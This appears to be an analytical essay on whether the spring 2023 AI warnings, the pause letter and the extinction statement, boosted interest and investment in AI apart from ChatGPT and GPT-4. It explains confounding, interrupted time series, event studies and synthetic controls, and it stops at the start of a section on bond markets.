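# Did the AI Warnings of 2023 Raise Interest and Investment in AI? Separating Their Effect from That of ChatGPT and GPT-4

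## The events of spring 2023 and the question they leave open

The AI warnings of 2023 were two public statements in which researchers, executives and other public figures warned that advanced AI might be catastrophic. In late March the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months (the *pause letter*). On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, published a single sentence on the risk of human extinction from AI (the *extinction statement*). Neither stopped the industry's growth, and some critics argue that the warnings contributed to it by making AI sound powerful and therefore worth owning.

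That claim is hard to test because OpenAI had launched its chatbot ChatGPT four months before the pause letter became public and released a stronger model, GPT-4, two weeks before. Both products would have drawn users, reporters and investors even without the warnings.

### The calendar

| Date | Event | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI launches ChatGPT | Release |
| 6 February 2023 | Google announces Bard, its rival chatbot | Release |
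| 14 March | OpenAI releases GPT-4; its competitor Anthropic releases Claude | Release |
| 22 March | Printed date of the pause letter | Warning |
| 28–29 March | The pause letter becomes public and the press reports it | Warning |
| 29 March | *Time* publishes an article by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, who wants an indefinite halt | Warning |
| Early May | Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, leaves Google and speaks about the dangers of AI | Warning |
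| 30 May | The extinction statement | Warning |

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described ChatGPT as an early demo and "very much a research release" in a launch thread that the programmer Simon Willison quotes on his weblog. By January 2023 more than 100 million people were using it, according to Shani Murray of the University of California, Irvine.

The table also leaves out many events. Platformer's *The AI industry really should slow down a little* discussed the pause letter alongside other news: someone had leaked a language model made by Meta, someone else had run it on a laptop, and OpenAI had released plug-ins that let GPT-4 connect to the internet. In May, two weeks before the extinction statement, Altman appeared before a Senate hearing on AI. The Los Angeles Times' *Prominent AI leaders warn of ‘risk of extinction’ from new technology* (2023) included a photograph of the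 hearing.

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all laboratories to pause the training of systems "more powerful than GPT-4", publicly and verifiably, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not agree. The request was narrow in that work on existing systems could continue. The letter also raised a wide range of worries, including propaganda, lost jobs and loss of control over civilisation, and proposed policies such as new regulators, tracking of large computing clusters, liability for harm and public money for safety research. Institute staff wrote the text in consultation with Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two prominent AI researchers, and several heads of AI non-profits, according to the institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). The signatories included Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve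 Wozniak and some people who ran AI companies, such as Emad Mostaque of Stability AI. The institute's page now lists 31,810 signatures.

The 22-word extinction statement declares that "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. It proposes no policy, and it made news because of who signed it. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) listed Hinton, Bengio and the heads of three leading laboratories: Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. No leader of Meta signed. The people warning of extinction in May therefore included heads of companies selling AI, which was much less true in March.

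### Which day counts as the letter's event

Measuring the letter's effect requires choosing a day when it could have begun, and the two candidates are a week apart. MIT Technology Review's *What’s changed since the “pause AI” letter six months ago?* (2023) counted six months from 22 March, the date printed on the letter, while Gizmodo's *Remember That Letter Calling for a Pause on AI?* put the signing on 29 March.

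Few people beyond those the institute had approached could have read the letter on the 22nd. It was under embargo, and the institute complained in its FAQ that people had shared it on social media too early, which also let pranksters add false names. Zach Stein-Perlman's forum post *FLI open letter* (2023) is timestamped 04:04 on 29 March, which was still the evening of the 28th in California if the forum's clock ran on universal time. The press followed within hours. Reuters' *Elon Musk and others urge AI pause, citing 'risks to society'* (2023) reported more than 1,000 signatories on the 29th. Two days later, Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* reported more than 1,800 and described the letter as "dated March 22".

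For any effect that works through readers, customers or investors, then, the event date is 28–29 March. A seven-day window that opens on the printed date, 22 March, closes on the 28th, just as the letter gets out, so almost nothing in it can be a reaction to the letter. A study using that window would wrongly credit the letter with any rise in interest caused by other events that week, such as OpenAI's announcement of its plug-ins on 23 March. The printed date also shortens the gap between GPT-4 and the letter from about fifteen days to eight, which makes it even harder for a regression model to separate their effects. Probably the cleanest treatment is to leave 22–28 March out of both the "before" and the "after" periods, since signatories and their acquaintances already knew the letter was coming.

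### The claim that warnings were advertising

On the day the letter made the news, Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, wrote on Twitter that it "further fuels A.I. hype" and that he suspected it would benefit the companies it was supposed to regulate. Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington whose work the letter cited, also thought it fed the hype. Fortune's AI editor reported both criticisms in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign* (Kahn, 2023). Neither critic offered a measurement of the letter's effect, and none was possible that day.

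Two days later, the columnist Brian Merchant proposed a mechanism in the Los Angeles Times' *Afraid of AI?* (2023). He argued that frightening talk makes ordinary people want to try the service and, more important for revenue, leads managers to buy the technology because they believe their competitors are about to. Merchant drew on the historian David Noble, who had found the same fear of missing out behind factory automation in the 1970s and 1980s. The mechanism is plausible, but Merchant applied it mainly to OpenAI's executives and their public worrying. He lists the pause letter as one piece of alarming news among several, including a Goldman Sachs report on jobs and a newspaper columnist's unsettling talk with Microsoft's Bing chatbot. If he is right about the mechanism, frightening talk was already increasing demand before the letter came out and would have continued to do so without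 it.

Critics made the charge more harshly against the extinction statement. In Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same*, Dylan Baker of the Distributed AI Research Institute called the statement "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm". A year later, Bender (2024) wrote in *"AI safety" is AI hype* that the rhetoric of AI's doomsayers was nearly indistinguishable from that of its boosters.

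A version of the argument is older than both warnings, and it came from people who take the risk seriously. Holden Karnofsky, a philanthropist and writer on AI risk, set it out in January 2023 in *Spreading messages to help with the most important century* (Karnofsky, 2023). He worried that "AI is powerful" is easier to grasp than "AI is dangerous to whoever builds it", so a listener may take in only the first message and rush to build AI. He wrote that one could even argue that efforts to raise awareness had done more harm than good by increasing investment in AI. He disagreed, explaining in a footnote on his blog, Cold Takes, that without these efforts he pictured a world with almost no awareness of the risk and no community working on it. But he granted that such a world "might also have more time left" before dangerous AI arrived, which left open the possibility that these efforts had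 sped up AI development.

Altman made a related remark in a tweet on 3 February 2023, which the newsletter Smoking Robot reproduces. He credited Yudkowsky with having done more than anyone else to accelerate artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at almost any task), by getting many of its builders interested in the subject and helping DeepMind get funded. The remark is a reason to take the mechanism seriously, but it concerns small audiences many years earlier, so it isn't evidence about a letter that reached the whole world in March 2023.

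The opponents deny different things. David Krueger, the AI researcher who first proposed a one-sentence statement, told Canadian parliamentarians that the "corporate PR stunt" reading was "demonstrably false" because the concerns go back decades, to before OpenAI or Anthropic existed (openparliament.ca). He is right about the history, but his answer concerns the signatories' motives, and even a sincere warning can help sell a product. The Future of Life Institute answered the question of whether its letter just fuelled hype by saying that AI systems really were becoming general and competitive with people. Even if that is true, it does not settle whether the letter attracted investment.

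Others disagree about the effect itself. Reid Hoffman, the investor and co-founder of LinkedIn, dismissed the letter as virtue signalling with no practical result. In January 2026, Gizmodo quoted Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, as saying that end-of-the-world messaging was "scaring people from making the investments in AI" that would make it safer and more useful. Nvidia sells the chips those investments buy, so Huang has an interest in the matter, as do most people in this dispute.

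Attention alone is not enough to show which camp is right. The signatories of the extinction statement wanted more of it. *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (DW, 2023) reports that the statement's preamble gave "open up discussion" as an aim. A jump in searches for AI at the end of March would be equally consistent with a public growing worried or growing eager to buy. Investment and hiring are better evidence, but they change more slowly.

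### Sequence and cause

In October 2023, looking back at the six-month pause the letter had asked for, Gizmodo reported that startups were working chatbots into their pitches, Meta and Amazon were shifting resources into AI, and OpenAI had carried on with newer models. It concluded that the "so-called pause was more like a firing gun". Albergotti (2023), in *Author of ‘pause AI’ letter reflects on its impact*, likewise observed that companies and consumers had only sped up their adoption of AI since the letter.

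Only the order of events supports the claim that the letter was the firing gun for the AI race, though the line is fair as a joke about a failed request. The same six months equally support the view that the letter had no effect, and Gizmodo's own headline was that it "didn't work". The race had also begun before the letter. Reuters noted on 31 March that rival companies had been rushing out products since ChatGPT, and by then Microsoft had already made its $10 billion deal with OpenAI.

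The order of events does not show the *counterfactual*, which is what would have happened without the event under study. For the pause letter, this means a spring of 2023 in which OpenAI still released GPT-4 on 14 March but the Future of Life Institute did not publish the letter. The letter's effect on attention, investment or hiring is the actual level in 2023 minus the level in that counterfactual. Nobody can observe the counterfactual level, so every method has to estimate it from other evidence.

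The main obstacle is *confounding*, the mixing of one event's effect with that of another cause that moves the same outcome. The causes run like this:

```
             capability releases
             (ChatGPT, GPT-4)
               |           |
               v           v
          warnings --?--> attention, investment, hiring
```

Releases raise attention and funding directly (right-hand arrow) and also prompt warnings (left-hand arrow). Warnings and investment would therefore rise together even if warnings had no effect on investment (the arrow with the question mark).

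Documents from the time support the left-hand arrow. The pause letter named GPT-4 in its request, cited OpenAI's technical report on it, and complained of a race among laboratories in "recent months". That same week, the technology site dot.LA described a familiar cycle in which a flood of alarm follows a wave of releases. If the institute had chosen its publication date at random, comparing the weeks before and after would tell us much more about the letter's effect. But it published when interest in AI was already climbing steeply, and it did so because of the same releases that were driving the climb. Other outcomes have further confounders. For example, the bank failures of March and Nvidia's results in May both moved share prices.

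### Why the credit may not divide

Suppose someone overcame these difficulties and learned the outcome in each of four possible worlds. The numbers below are invented. They show how far attention or money, in arbitrary units, rises above its level in the world with neither event.

| | No letter | Letter |
|---|---|---|
| **No GPT-4** | 0 | 5 |
| **GPT-4** | 60 | 100 |

The letter's effect, as defined above, is 100 − 60 = 40 units. Without GPT-4, the same letter would add only 5, since few people would care about pausing something they had never seen. The release adds 60 units without the letter and 95 with it. The remaining 35 of the 100 units (100 − 60 − 5) occur only when both events happen.

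There may therefore be no single answer to what share of the boom was due to the letter. The letter's share is 40% if the release is counted first and 5% if the letter is counted first. Removing only the letter would shrink the boom by 40%, and removing only the release would shrink it by 95%, so the two losses add up to more than the whole boom. Averaging the letter's share over the two orders, a rule game theorists call the Shapley value, gives 22.5%, but the letter would not have that effect in any possible scenario.

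The figure to look for is the 40, since GPT-4 did come out. The 5 does not quite make sense, because a letter about systems more powerful than GPT-4 could not exist without GPT-4, and the institute would have had to write a different one. Without the letter, some other events would not have happened as they did. Yudkowsky's article in *Time* argued that the letter did not go far enough, so it could not have appeared in that form, though Hinton might well have left Google anyway. The extinction statement of 30 May needs a different comparison, with a world that has GPT-4 and the pause letter and lacks only the statement.

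It is also unclear whether the letter helped or hurt the industry. If the 100 in the table were 55, the letter would have reduced AI's rise by 5 units, as Huang would expect. A reporter looking back in October 2023 would still have seen AI rise from 0 to 55 and could have made the same joke about the gun.

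## Interrupted time series when two events fall two weeks apart

One way to estimate the counterfactual is with an *interrupted time series*, a model that projects the outcome's earlier course past an event. Researchers then treat the difference between the projection and the actual figures as the event's effect. The method is common in public health because a new law usually reaches a whole population at once, leaving no unaffected group for comparison. The pause letter presents the same problem, since everyone who followed the news could hear of it on the same day.

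Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini (2016), in *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions*, teach the method with Italy's ban on smoking in public places, which began on 10 January 2005. They used 59 months of data on hospital admissions for acute coronary events, 36 of them from before the ban, and estimated that admissions fell by 11% when the ban began. The case suits the method well because the ban started on a known day, earlier research had found that smoke's acute risks to the heart disappear quickly, and three years of data showed the existing trend in admissions.

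### The segmented regression

The standard model fits one straight line before the event and another after it:

```
Y(t) = β0 + β1·t + β2·X(t) + β3·(t − T0)·X(t) + e(t)
```

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Y(t) | The outcome in period t, for example searches for AI in a given week |
| t | The number of periods since the series began |
| T0 | The period in which the event happens |
| X(t) | 0 before the event, 1 from T0 onwards |
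| β0 | The level at the start of the series |
| β1 | The earlier trend, as change per period |
| β2 | The step, a jump in level at T0 |
| β3 | The change of slope after the event |
| e(t) | The error, meaning whatever the lines do not fit |

The counterfactual is the first line, β0 + β1·t, continued past T0. The estimated effect k periods after the event is therefore β2 + β3·k.

The tutorial originally printed the fourth term as β3·t·X(t), without subtracting T0. Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini corrected it in a 2020 corrigendum. The error matters if readers interpret β2 as the jump. Suppose a series does not jump at week 11 but starts climbing two units a week faster. The corrected equation gives a β2 of 0 and a slope change of 2, while the original gives a β2 of −22, which a reader could easily report as a sudden drop.

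### What the projection takes for granted

The model assumes that the earlier trend would have continued without the event. For AI in 2023 this is a large assumption, because the earlier trend was the spread of ChatGPT. For example, an index of interest in AI might rise from 20 in the first week of 2023 to 38 in the tenth. A straight line rising two points a week would fit those ten weeks, and so would exponential growth of about 7.4% a week. The two curves are never more than 1.5 points apart in that period, so ordinary noise would hide the difference. By week 52, however, the line reaches 122 and the exponential curve about 760. The index might also have levelled out at 40 as the novelty of ChatGPT wore off. If the index stood at 100 in December, an analyst would estimate that the events of March had raised it by 60 points using the plateau, lowered it by 22 using the line, or lowered it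 by about 660 using the exponential curve.

Starting the series earlier does not solve this. ChatGPT launched only fifteen weeks before GPT-4, and those weeks include Christmas and the announcement of Bard. Data from before ChatGPT show the trend without it. Lopez Bernal and colleagues note that extra observations do not always help when the historical trend has changed substantially.

The model also assumes that nothing else changed the outcome at the same time. The tutorial treats simultaneous events as a special category of confounder, and suggests adding a variable for any that the researcher can measure, or a comparison series that the event being studied should not have affected. The rest of this section examines whether a variable for GPT-4 can separate its effect from that of the letter.

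The ordinary formula for the standard error (the typical distance between an estimate and the truth) assumes that the errors are independent, but in a time series they seldom are. If interest in AI is unusually high this week for some reason outside the model, it will probably still be high next week, so two neighbouring weeks carry less information than two unrelated ones. Ignoring this *serial correlation* usually makes results look more certain than they are. Analysts can test the residuals for it, for instance with the Breusch–Godfrey test, and then either widen the standard errors with the Newey–West method or model the correlation directly.

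### Two steps in 52 weeks

Take the 52 full weeks of 2023, counting from Sunday 1 January. GPT-4 arrives in week 11 and the press coverage of the letter in week 13, which leaves 10 weeks before GPT-4, 2 weeks between the events and 40 weeks from the letter onwards. To keep the arithmetic visible, leave out the trends and give each event only a step:

```
Y(t) = a + g·GPT4(t) + l·LETTER(t) + e(t)
```

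GPT4(t) changes from 0 to 1 in week 11 and LETTER(t) in week 13. The two variables have the same value in 50 of the 52 weeks, and they correlate at 0.89. With so few terms, the regression's estimates are just differences between averages:

```
g = average of weeks 11–12  −  average of weeks 1–10
l = average of weeks 13–52  −  average of weeks 11–12
```

The counterfactual for the letter, a world with GPT-4 but no letter, therefore rests on two weeks in March. If the errors are independent with standard deviation σ, the standard error of l is σ·√(1/40 + 1/2), or 0.72σ. A model with only the letter's step uses all 12 earlier weeks for comparison, and its standard error is σ·√(1/40 + 1/12), or 0.33σ. Adding a step for GPT-4 makes the standard error 2.2 times as large. Collecting more data after the letter would hardly help, because even an endless series would only reduce the standard error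 to 0.71σ.

Richer models need more from the same fortnight. This table takes σ to be 5 points on the index.

| Model | Standard error of the letter's step |
|---|---|
| Letter's step only | 1.6 |
| Both steps | 3.6 |
| Both steps and one common trend | 3.9 |
| Common trend, both steps and a change of slope at each event | 11.3 |

In the last row, the model fits a separate line to weeks 11 and 12 and extends it to week 13 to estimate where the index would have stood without the letter. A line through two points always fits perfectly, however noisy the data. An effect of 20 points would be hard to tell from zero.

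The full model works when events are far apart. *Impact of a two-dose varicella vaccination strategy and public health measures*, a study of chickenpox in the Chinese city of Shengzhou, fitted steps and slope changes for a second vaccine dose in July 2014 and for the COVID-19 measures of January 2020. The researchers could observe the level and trend under the vaccine policy alone for the 66 months between the two events. They found serial correlation and used Newey–West standard errors. Even with that much data, the 95% interval for the vaccine's immediate effect, an estimated fall of 0.75 monthly cases per 100,000 people, ran from 0.11 to 1.40.

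Serial correlation also makes the estimate of the letter's effect less precise. If each week's error correlates at 0.6 with the previous week's, the true standard error in the two-step model is about 0.91σ, while the ordinary formula still gives 0.72σ. In the letter-only model, the true standard error is about 0.60σ against a reported 0.33σ, so that model would look almost twice as precise as it is. It is sensible to leave out the days when the letter was circulating under embargo, but dropping week 12, which contains most of those days, leaves only one week between the events and raises the standard error under independence to 1.01σ.

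Monthly data cannot separate the two effects if each month is coded as wholly before or after an event. Both events happened in March, so their columns of zeros and ones are identical, and only the sum of their effects can be estimated. Statistical software will typically drop one column and attribute the combined effect to the event that remains. An analyst could instead code March by the share of the month that followed each event, about 0.58 for GPT-4 and 0.10 for the letter. The software would then report two estimates, but the split between them would depend entirely on the March data point and on the assumption that both effects were immediate.

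### Leaving GPT-4 out, and putting it in

Omitting GPT-4 from the model gives a smaller standard error, but the letter's estimated effect can then include GPT-4's. Suppose GPT-4 adds 30 points at once and the letter adds nothing. The 40 weeks after the letter are all 30 points higher, while the 12 weeks before it are 5 points higher on average, because only two of them follow GPT-4. In the letter-only model, the estimated letter effect is therefore 25 points.

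*Methodological considerations for estimating policy effects in the context of co-occurring policies* (Griffin, Schuler and colleagues, 2021) measured this kind of error in a simulation. The simulation used 18 years of opioid death rates in the 50 American states, assigned two imaginary policies with known effects to a random group of states, and tested how well standard regressions recovered those effects. When the policies came within about a year of each other and the regression ignored one of them, it overstated the other's effect by 82% or 90%, depending on the type of model. Including both policies cut the average error to under 2% in the better model, though the estimates became much less precise.

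That is encouraging for a two-event model, but the good result came from simulations in which the order of the policies varied from state to state. When one policy always came first, even the correct model overstated its effect by 11–23% and understated that of the later policy by 6–24%. Griffin and colleagues explain that a fixed order gives the model less information, because the later policy never appears without the earlier one. A German evaluation of pandemic restrictions, *Preparing for a future COVID-19 wave*, had the same problem with real data. No German state had introduced contact restrictions before any other measure, so the evaluation warns that its estimate for them is probably biased. The pause letter is a harder case than either of these, because GPT-4 and the letter were each released only once, worldwide and in that order, so no country received the letter without the model.

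Matthay, Hagan and colleagues (2021), in *The Revolution Will Be Hard to Evaluate*, examined 13 databases of social policies and found that governments adopt related policies so close together that the variance of a single policy's estimated effect rises by a median factor of 57. The loss of precision is smaller in the weekly example, where the variance rises only about fivefold. If both events had immediate and lasting effects, a large effect of the letter would still be detectable in weekly data.

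Matthay and colleagues suggest that when policies always arrive as a set, it may be more useful to estimate their combined effect. This works well for March 2023. The combined effect is the average of weeks 13–52 minus the average of weeks 1–10, and its standard error is 0.35σ, about half that of the letter's step. But the combined effect doesn't show how much of the rise in interest in AI came from the warnings, which is the disputed question. Nobody disputes that something in March 2023 raised interest.

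### A response that builds up

Collinearity makes the estimate of the letter's effect noisy. A wrong assumption about how quickly people responded to GPT-4 also biases that estimate, and I expect that no amount of data from later in the year would reveal the error.

 

Suppose GPT-4 raises the index above its earlier level by 10 points in the first week, 20 in the second and 30 in every later week, as people get access and tell their colleagues, and the letter has no effect. The average increase is 15 points in the two weeks between the events and 30 afterwards, so the two-step regression gets the combined effect of 30 right but attributes 15 points to GPT-4 and 15 to the letter. Nothing in the output looks suspicious. In data with no other noise, the letter's estimate would be about 20 times its reported standard error, because the regression misses the data only in the first two weeks,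 by 5 points each.

The error can also go the other way. If the release of GPT-4 raises interest by 40 points in the first week, 30 in the second, and a steady 20 after that, the same regression estimates that the letter reduced interest by 15 points. A letter with no effect could therefore produce a significant result supporting either the view that warnings advertise AI or the view that they scare people off.

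A better model of GPT-4's effect would solve the problem if anyone knew its true course. The data do not supply it, because these three accounts of the first example produce exactly the same series:

| Account | GPT-4's effect in weeks 11, 12 and 13–52 | Letter's effect from week 13 |
|---|---|---|
| The letter did nothing | 10, 20, 30 | 0 |
| GPT-4's effect had levelled out | 10, 20, 20 | +10 |
| The letter held back a stronger rise | 10, 20, 40 | −10 |

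Replacing GPT-4's step with a variable that matches the exact shape of its effect, rising through one third and two thirds to one as in the first account, removes the bias. But this variable correlates with the letter's step at 0.97, and the letter's standard error rises to 1.37σ, about four times that of the letter-only model. Griffin and colleagues found the same loss of precision when they phased in their imaginary policies over three years. For policies less than about a year apart, the variance was eight times as large as with immediate effects.

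The letter's effect may not have been a permanent step either. If the letter added 12 points for four weeks and then nothing, the model would average that over forty weeks and give an estimate of 1.2. If it worked through investment, the effect might have taken months to appear, by which time other events had intervened. Because the letter's variable stays at 1 until the end of December, its estimate also includes effects of later events that the model omits. For example, if an unmodelled event in the week of the extinction statement added a lasting 20 points, the estimate for the March letter would rise by 15.5.

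Lopez Bernal and colleagues advise researchers to choose the form of the response in advance, based on what they know about the mechanism rather than on the outcome data. They illustrate six possible forms, including a temporary jump and a change of slope after a delay. Medical evidence could guide the choice for a smoking ban, but there was little evidence to guide it for an open letter about AI. An analyst who tries all six forms for both events has 36 combinations to pick from.

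### Why daily data help less than they seem to

Daily data give fourteen observations between the two events instead of two, but if daily errors are independent, the standard error of the letter's estimated effect in the two-step model does not change. There are seven times as many observations, but each is correspondingly noisier than a weekly average. If the errors are serially correlated, the extra observations add even less information than their number suggests.

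Daily data can allow a narrow window around an event. *Regression discontinuity and event studies* (2017), a post on the econometrician Francis Diebold's blog, argues that a break is comparatively easy to attribute to an event when the windows on both sides are narrow, as they can be with asset prices. With wide windows, the researcher has to model both periods well enough to rule out every other cause, which the post calls "very challenging, but not hopeless". It praises the economists Catherine Hausman and David Rapson for beginning to connect event studies with regression discontinuity, a method that compares cases just on either side of a threshold, which in a time series is a date.

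A narrow window around the letter would compare, say, 27 March with 30 March, and assume that GPT-4's effect changed smoothly over those few days. A sharp jump in news coverage or searches on the 29th would then be reasonable evidence of an immediate response to the letter. It would be little evidence of a lasting response, because testing for one requires a longer window, and the result would then depend on how interest in GPT-4 would have developed without the letter. The narrow window is least useful for the outcomes that matter most to the dispute, since companies do not usually raise a funding round or fill a job within three days.

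### The design in use: news headlines after ChatGPT

In *Did ChatGPT or Copilot use alter the style of internet news headlines?*, Brogly and McElroy (2025) used interrupted time series to test whether headlines changed in style after AI releases gave journalists access to chatbots. Whether interest in AI rose is a different question, but the design is the same. They collected 451 million headlines and links from 26,212 news websites between September 2016 and June 2023. They then computed 175 language features, such as the frequency of pronouns or numbers, and averaged each one by day, which gave 708 days of data.

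For each feature, the researchers fitted one regression using ChatGPT's release date and another using that of Microsoft's assistant Copilot. They looked for a significant change in slope in each of the 350 regressions. As a check, they repeated this with the release dates of earlier models that were unlikely to have affected newsrooms, such as Gopher, a DeepMind model that, as far as they knew, had never had a public interface.

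The method did poorly on this check. Brogly and McElroy discarded 91 features, 52% of the total, because they changed significantly not only after ChatGPT or Copilot but also after at least one of the earlier models. With four earlier dates and a 5% threshold, independent tests would flag only about 19% of features by chance. Slow drifts in the data or serial correlation could produce such a result. The researchers had corrected for serial correlation in an earlier study but did not do so here because of limits on time and memory.

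They found no sustained change in 44 features and a change they considered credible in 13, and concluded that the chatbots may have had only a limited influence on headlines. Even the 13 are doubtful, because 350 regressions at a 5% threshold would produce about 17 or 18 significant results if no feature had changed, and they mention no correction for the number of tests. Some of the 13 have p-values below 0.001 at the ChatGPT date, which chance alone would rarely produce, but p-values that ignore serial correlation are likely to be too small.

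The separate regressions are the most relevant part of the design for the pause letter. The data end in June 2023, so the two releases were at most seven months apart, and neither regression controls for the other release. A lasting change caused by ChatGPT could therefore appear as an effect of Copilot. The same group's earlier study, on clickbait, put five events into a single regression. An analyst who ran separate regressions for GPT-4 and the letter would probably find that both had large effects, and could find this even if the letter had none.

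## Market prices, event studies and placebo dates

It is hard to separate the effects of GPT-4 and the pause letter with a segmented regression on weekly data, because there are only two weeks of data between them. Financial prices are better suited to the problem because traders can respond to news within minutes. An *event study* compares a price's movement during a short *event window*, which can be a single day, with its normal behaviour.

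### Abnormal returns

The usual measure is the *abnormal return*, the part of a share's daily gain or loss that the movement of the whole market does not account for:

```
AR(t) = R(t) − [a + b·M(t)]
```

R(t) is the share's return on day t and M(t) is the market's. Researchers estimate a and b from an earlier period without the event. Suppose an AI company's share usually moves 1.5% for every 1% the market moves. On the day of an announcement the market rises 2% and the share rises 5%. The normal return would have been 3%, so the abnormal return is 2%.

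Whether 2% is a lot depends on how much the share normally fluctuates. If its abnormal returns have a standard deviation of 1.5% on days without news, a one-day abnormal return has to be about 3% in either direction to be significant at the 5% level. For a longer window, researchers add up the daily abnormal returns, and the total varies more than a single day's return. Over the 31 days from 15 days before an event to 15 days after it, the standard deviation of the total is 1.5% × √31, or about 8.4%, so the total has to be about 16% in either direction to be significant.

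The result of an event study also depends on how "normal" returns are defined. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, 2026) ranked companies by how closely their share prices follow the growth of AI use. Around releases by leading AI laboratories, the most exposed companies' shares outperformed those of the least exposed by 1.7% over five days. Adjusting for other known patterns in share returns, such as the tendency of recent winners to keep winning, reduced the gap to 0.9%, which was significant only at the 10% level.

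Daily returns remove most of the collinearity between GPT-4 and the letter. In the 52-week regression, the variables for the two events correlate at 0.89, because each changes to 1 when its event occurs and stays there for the rest of the year. In a year of daily returns, each variable is 1 on the day of its event and 0 on the other 249 trading days, so the two correlate at −0.004.

An analyst could convert searches into daily changes in the same way, but prices have the advantage that traders act on what they expect. If investors understood on 14 March that GPT-4 would win users for months, share prices rose that day and did not need to rise again as the users arrived. The gradual response to GPT-4, which made the letter falsely appear to have an effect in the regression, would then not affect the abnormal return on 29 March.

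This argument depends on investors reacting promptly, which they do not always do. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) points out that the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025, but the large fall in Nvidia's shares that commentators attributed to it came a week later, on 27 January. If some investors took two weeks to work out what GPT-4 meant, their purchases would coincide with the letter.

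### Leaks, overlapping windows and what a price measures

News can also reach the market early. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025), a study of bond prices around AI releases, notes that the testing organisation METR had access to OpenAI's GPT-4.5 seven days before the public did. Signatories of the pause letter knew of it from 22 March at the latest, five trading days before the press coverage. An event window that opens on the day of publication misses any earlier trading by people who already knew.

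Starting the window earlier could address this, but it may also bring in the release of GPT-4, which came only 11 trading days before the letter. A window of 15 trading days on either side of GPT-4's release runs from 21 February to 4 April and includes the letter, and an equally long window around the letter includes GPT-4's release. The longest symmetric windows that do not overlap extend five trading days each way. At that length, the letter's window opens on 22 March, so it covers the embargo but also includes OpenAI's announcement of plug-ins.

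A mistaken date matters more in an event study than in a weekly regression. Reference lists such as the one in *Why They're Worried* (2023), a study of the letter's signatories, give the letter's printed date. A three-day window centred on that date would close several days before the letter became public.

Even a perfectly timed price reaction does not measure the kind of investment that concerns the critics. When one investor buys an Nvidia share from another, Nvidia receives nothing. A higher share price makes it easier for a company to raise money, but the company may not do so. Andrews and Farboodi also point out that a share price can rise because investors expect larger profits or because they discount future profits less heavily, and the price alone does not show which. OpenAI and Anthropic, the companies most directly concerned, were not publicly traded in 2023.

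The direction of a price reaction would also be ambiguous. If investors thought governments might enforce the pause, they could have expected Microsoft, which had a stake in OpenAI, to have six months without stronger competitors. Microsoft's shares might then have risen even if nobody had become more excited about AI.

### Prices after the launch of ChatGPT

Researchers have found sizeable market reactions to at least one capability release. *Generative AI and Firm Values* (Eisfeldt, Schubert and Zhang, 2023) estimates how much of each company's work generative AI could affect, based on the tasks its staff perform. Programmers score high and health workers low, according to the researchers' summary for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance (2024).

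According to UCLA Anderson Review, the researchers used the scores to sort companies into five groups by exposure. They then formed a portfolio that buys the most exposed group and bets against the least exposed, so that news that moves all shares equally cancels out. This "Artificial Minus Human" portfolio earned 5% in the two weeks after ChatGPT's launch. A later version of the paper, by Eisfeldt, Schubert and colleagues (2024), gives 0.44% a day, which compounds to about 4.5% over ten trading days.

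The same portfolio could be used to test the effect of the pause letter. The return data run from 15 November 2022 to 31 March 2023, so they include GPT-4's release and the first three trading days after the letter became public. But the 5% figure covers only the two weeks after ChatGPT's launch. A return over the whole period would combine the effects of all three events, and the portfolio would not cancel out other news that affects software companies and hospitals differently.

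In *The Influence of ChatGPT on Artificial Intelligence Related Crypto Assets*, Saggu and Ante (2023) studied ChatGPT's effect on digital currencies and tokens whose projects involve AI, most of which had no connection to OpenAI. According to its full title, the paper uses a *synthetic control*, a method that estimates what would have happened without the event from a weighted average of assets the event did not affect. The researcher chooses weights so that the average closely follows the affected asset before the event, and treats any later gap between the two as the effect.

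For example, suppose a mix of 70% coin A and 30% coin B closely tracked an AI coin before ChatGPT's release. Afterwards, A falls 10%, B rises 5% and the AI coin rises 8%. The mix changes by 0.7·(−10) + 0.3·5 = −5.5%, so the estimated effect is 8 − (−5.5) = 13.5 percentage points. Comparing the AI coin with coin A alone would give 18 points.

Saggu and Ante used a related method, *synthetic difference-in-differences*. Ordinary difference-in-differences subtracts the change in an unaffected group from the change in the affected one, and is valid only if the two would otherwise have moved in parallel. Saggu and Ante's tests of that assumption gave mixed results. The synthetic version addresses this problem with two sets of weights. One set makes the comparison assets run parallel to the AI assets before the launch, though possibly at a constant distance from them. The other gives more weight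 to the pre-launch days that most resemble the period after the launch.

One study compared 16 AI crypto assets with 15 of the largest other crypto assets between October 2022 and January 2023. The estimated effect of ChatGPT's launch on the AI assets was 10.7–15.6% after one month and 35.5–41.3% after two. In a broader sample of 86 AI assets, the significant estimates were 5.7–6.9% and 9.8–13.2%. Google searches for AI helped explain the returns of AI assets only after the launch, and financial newswires had little influence, which suggests that the buyers were mostly members of the public.

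This gives some support to the idea that attention alone can raise prices, since the tokens were unrelated to ChatGPT and gained no new abilities when it appeared. An alarming letter might conceivably raise prices too. But the two-month figure is a weaker measure of the launch's effect than the one-month figure, because it includes January 2023, when Microsoft announced its large investment in OpenAI. The weights cannot remove the effect of later news that raised the prices of AI tokens but not of other tokens.

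A synthetic control for the pause letter would need comparison assets whose prices responded to GPT-4 but not to the letter. No such group is apparent. An AI token that responded to one probably responded to the other, and a token that responded to neither can't be used to estimate how GPT-4 would have continued to affect prices without the letter.

### Thirty releases and the bond market

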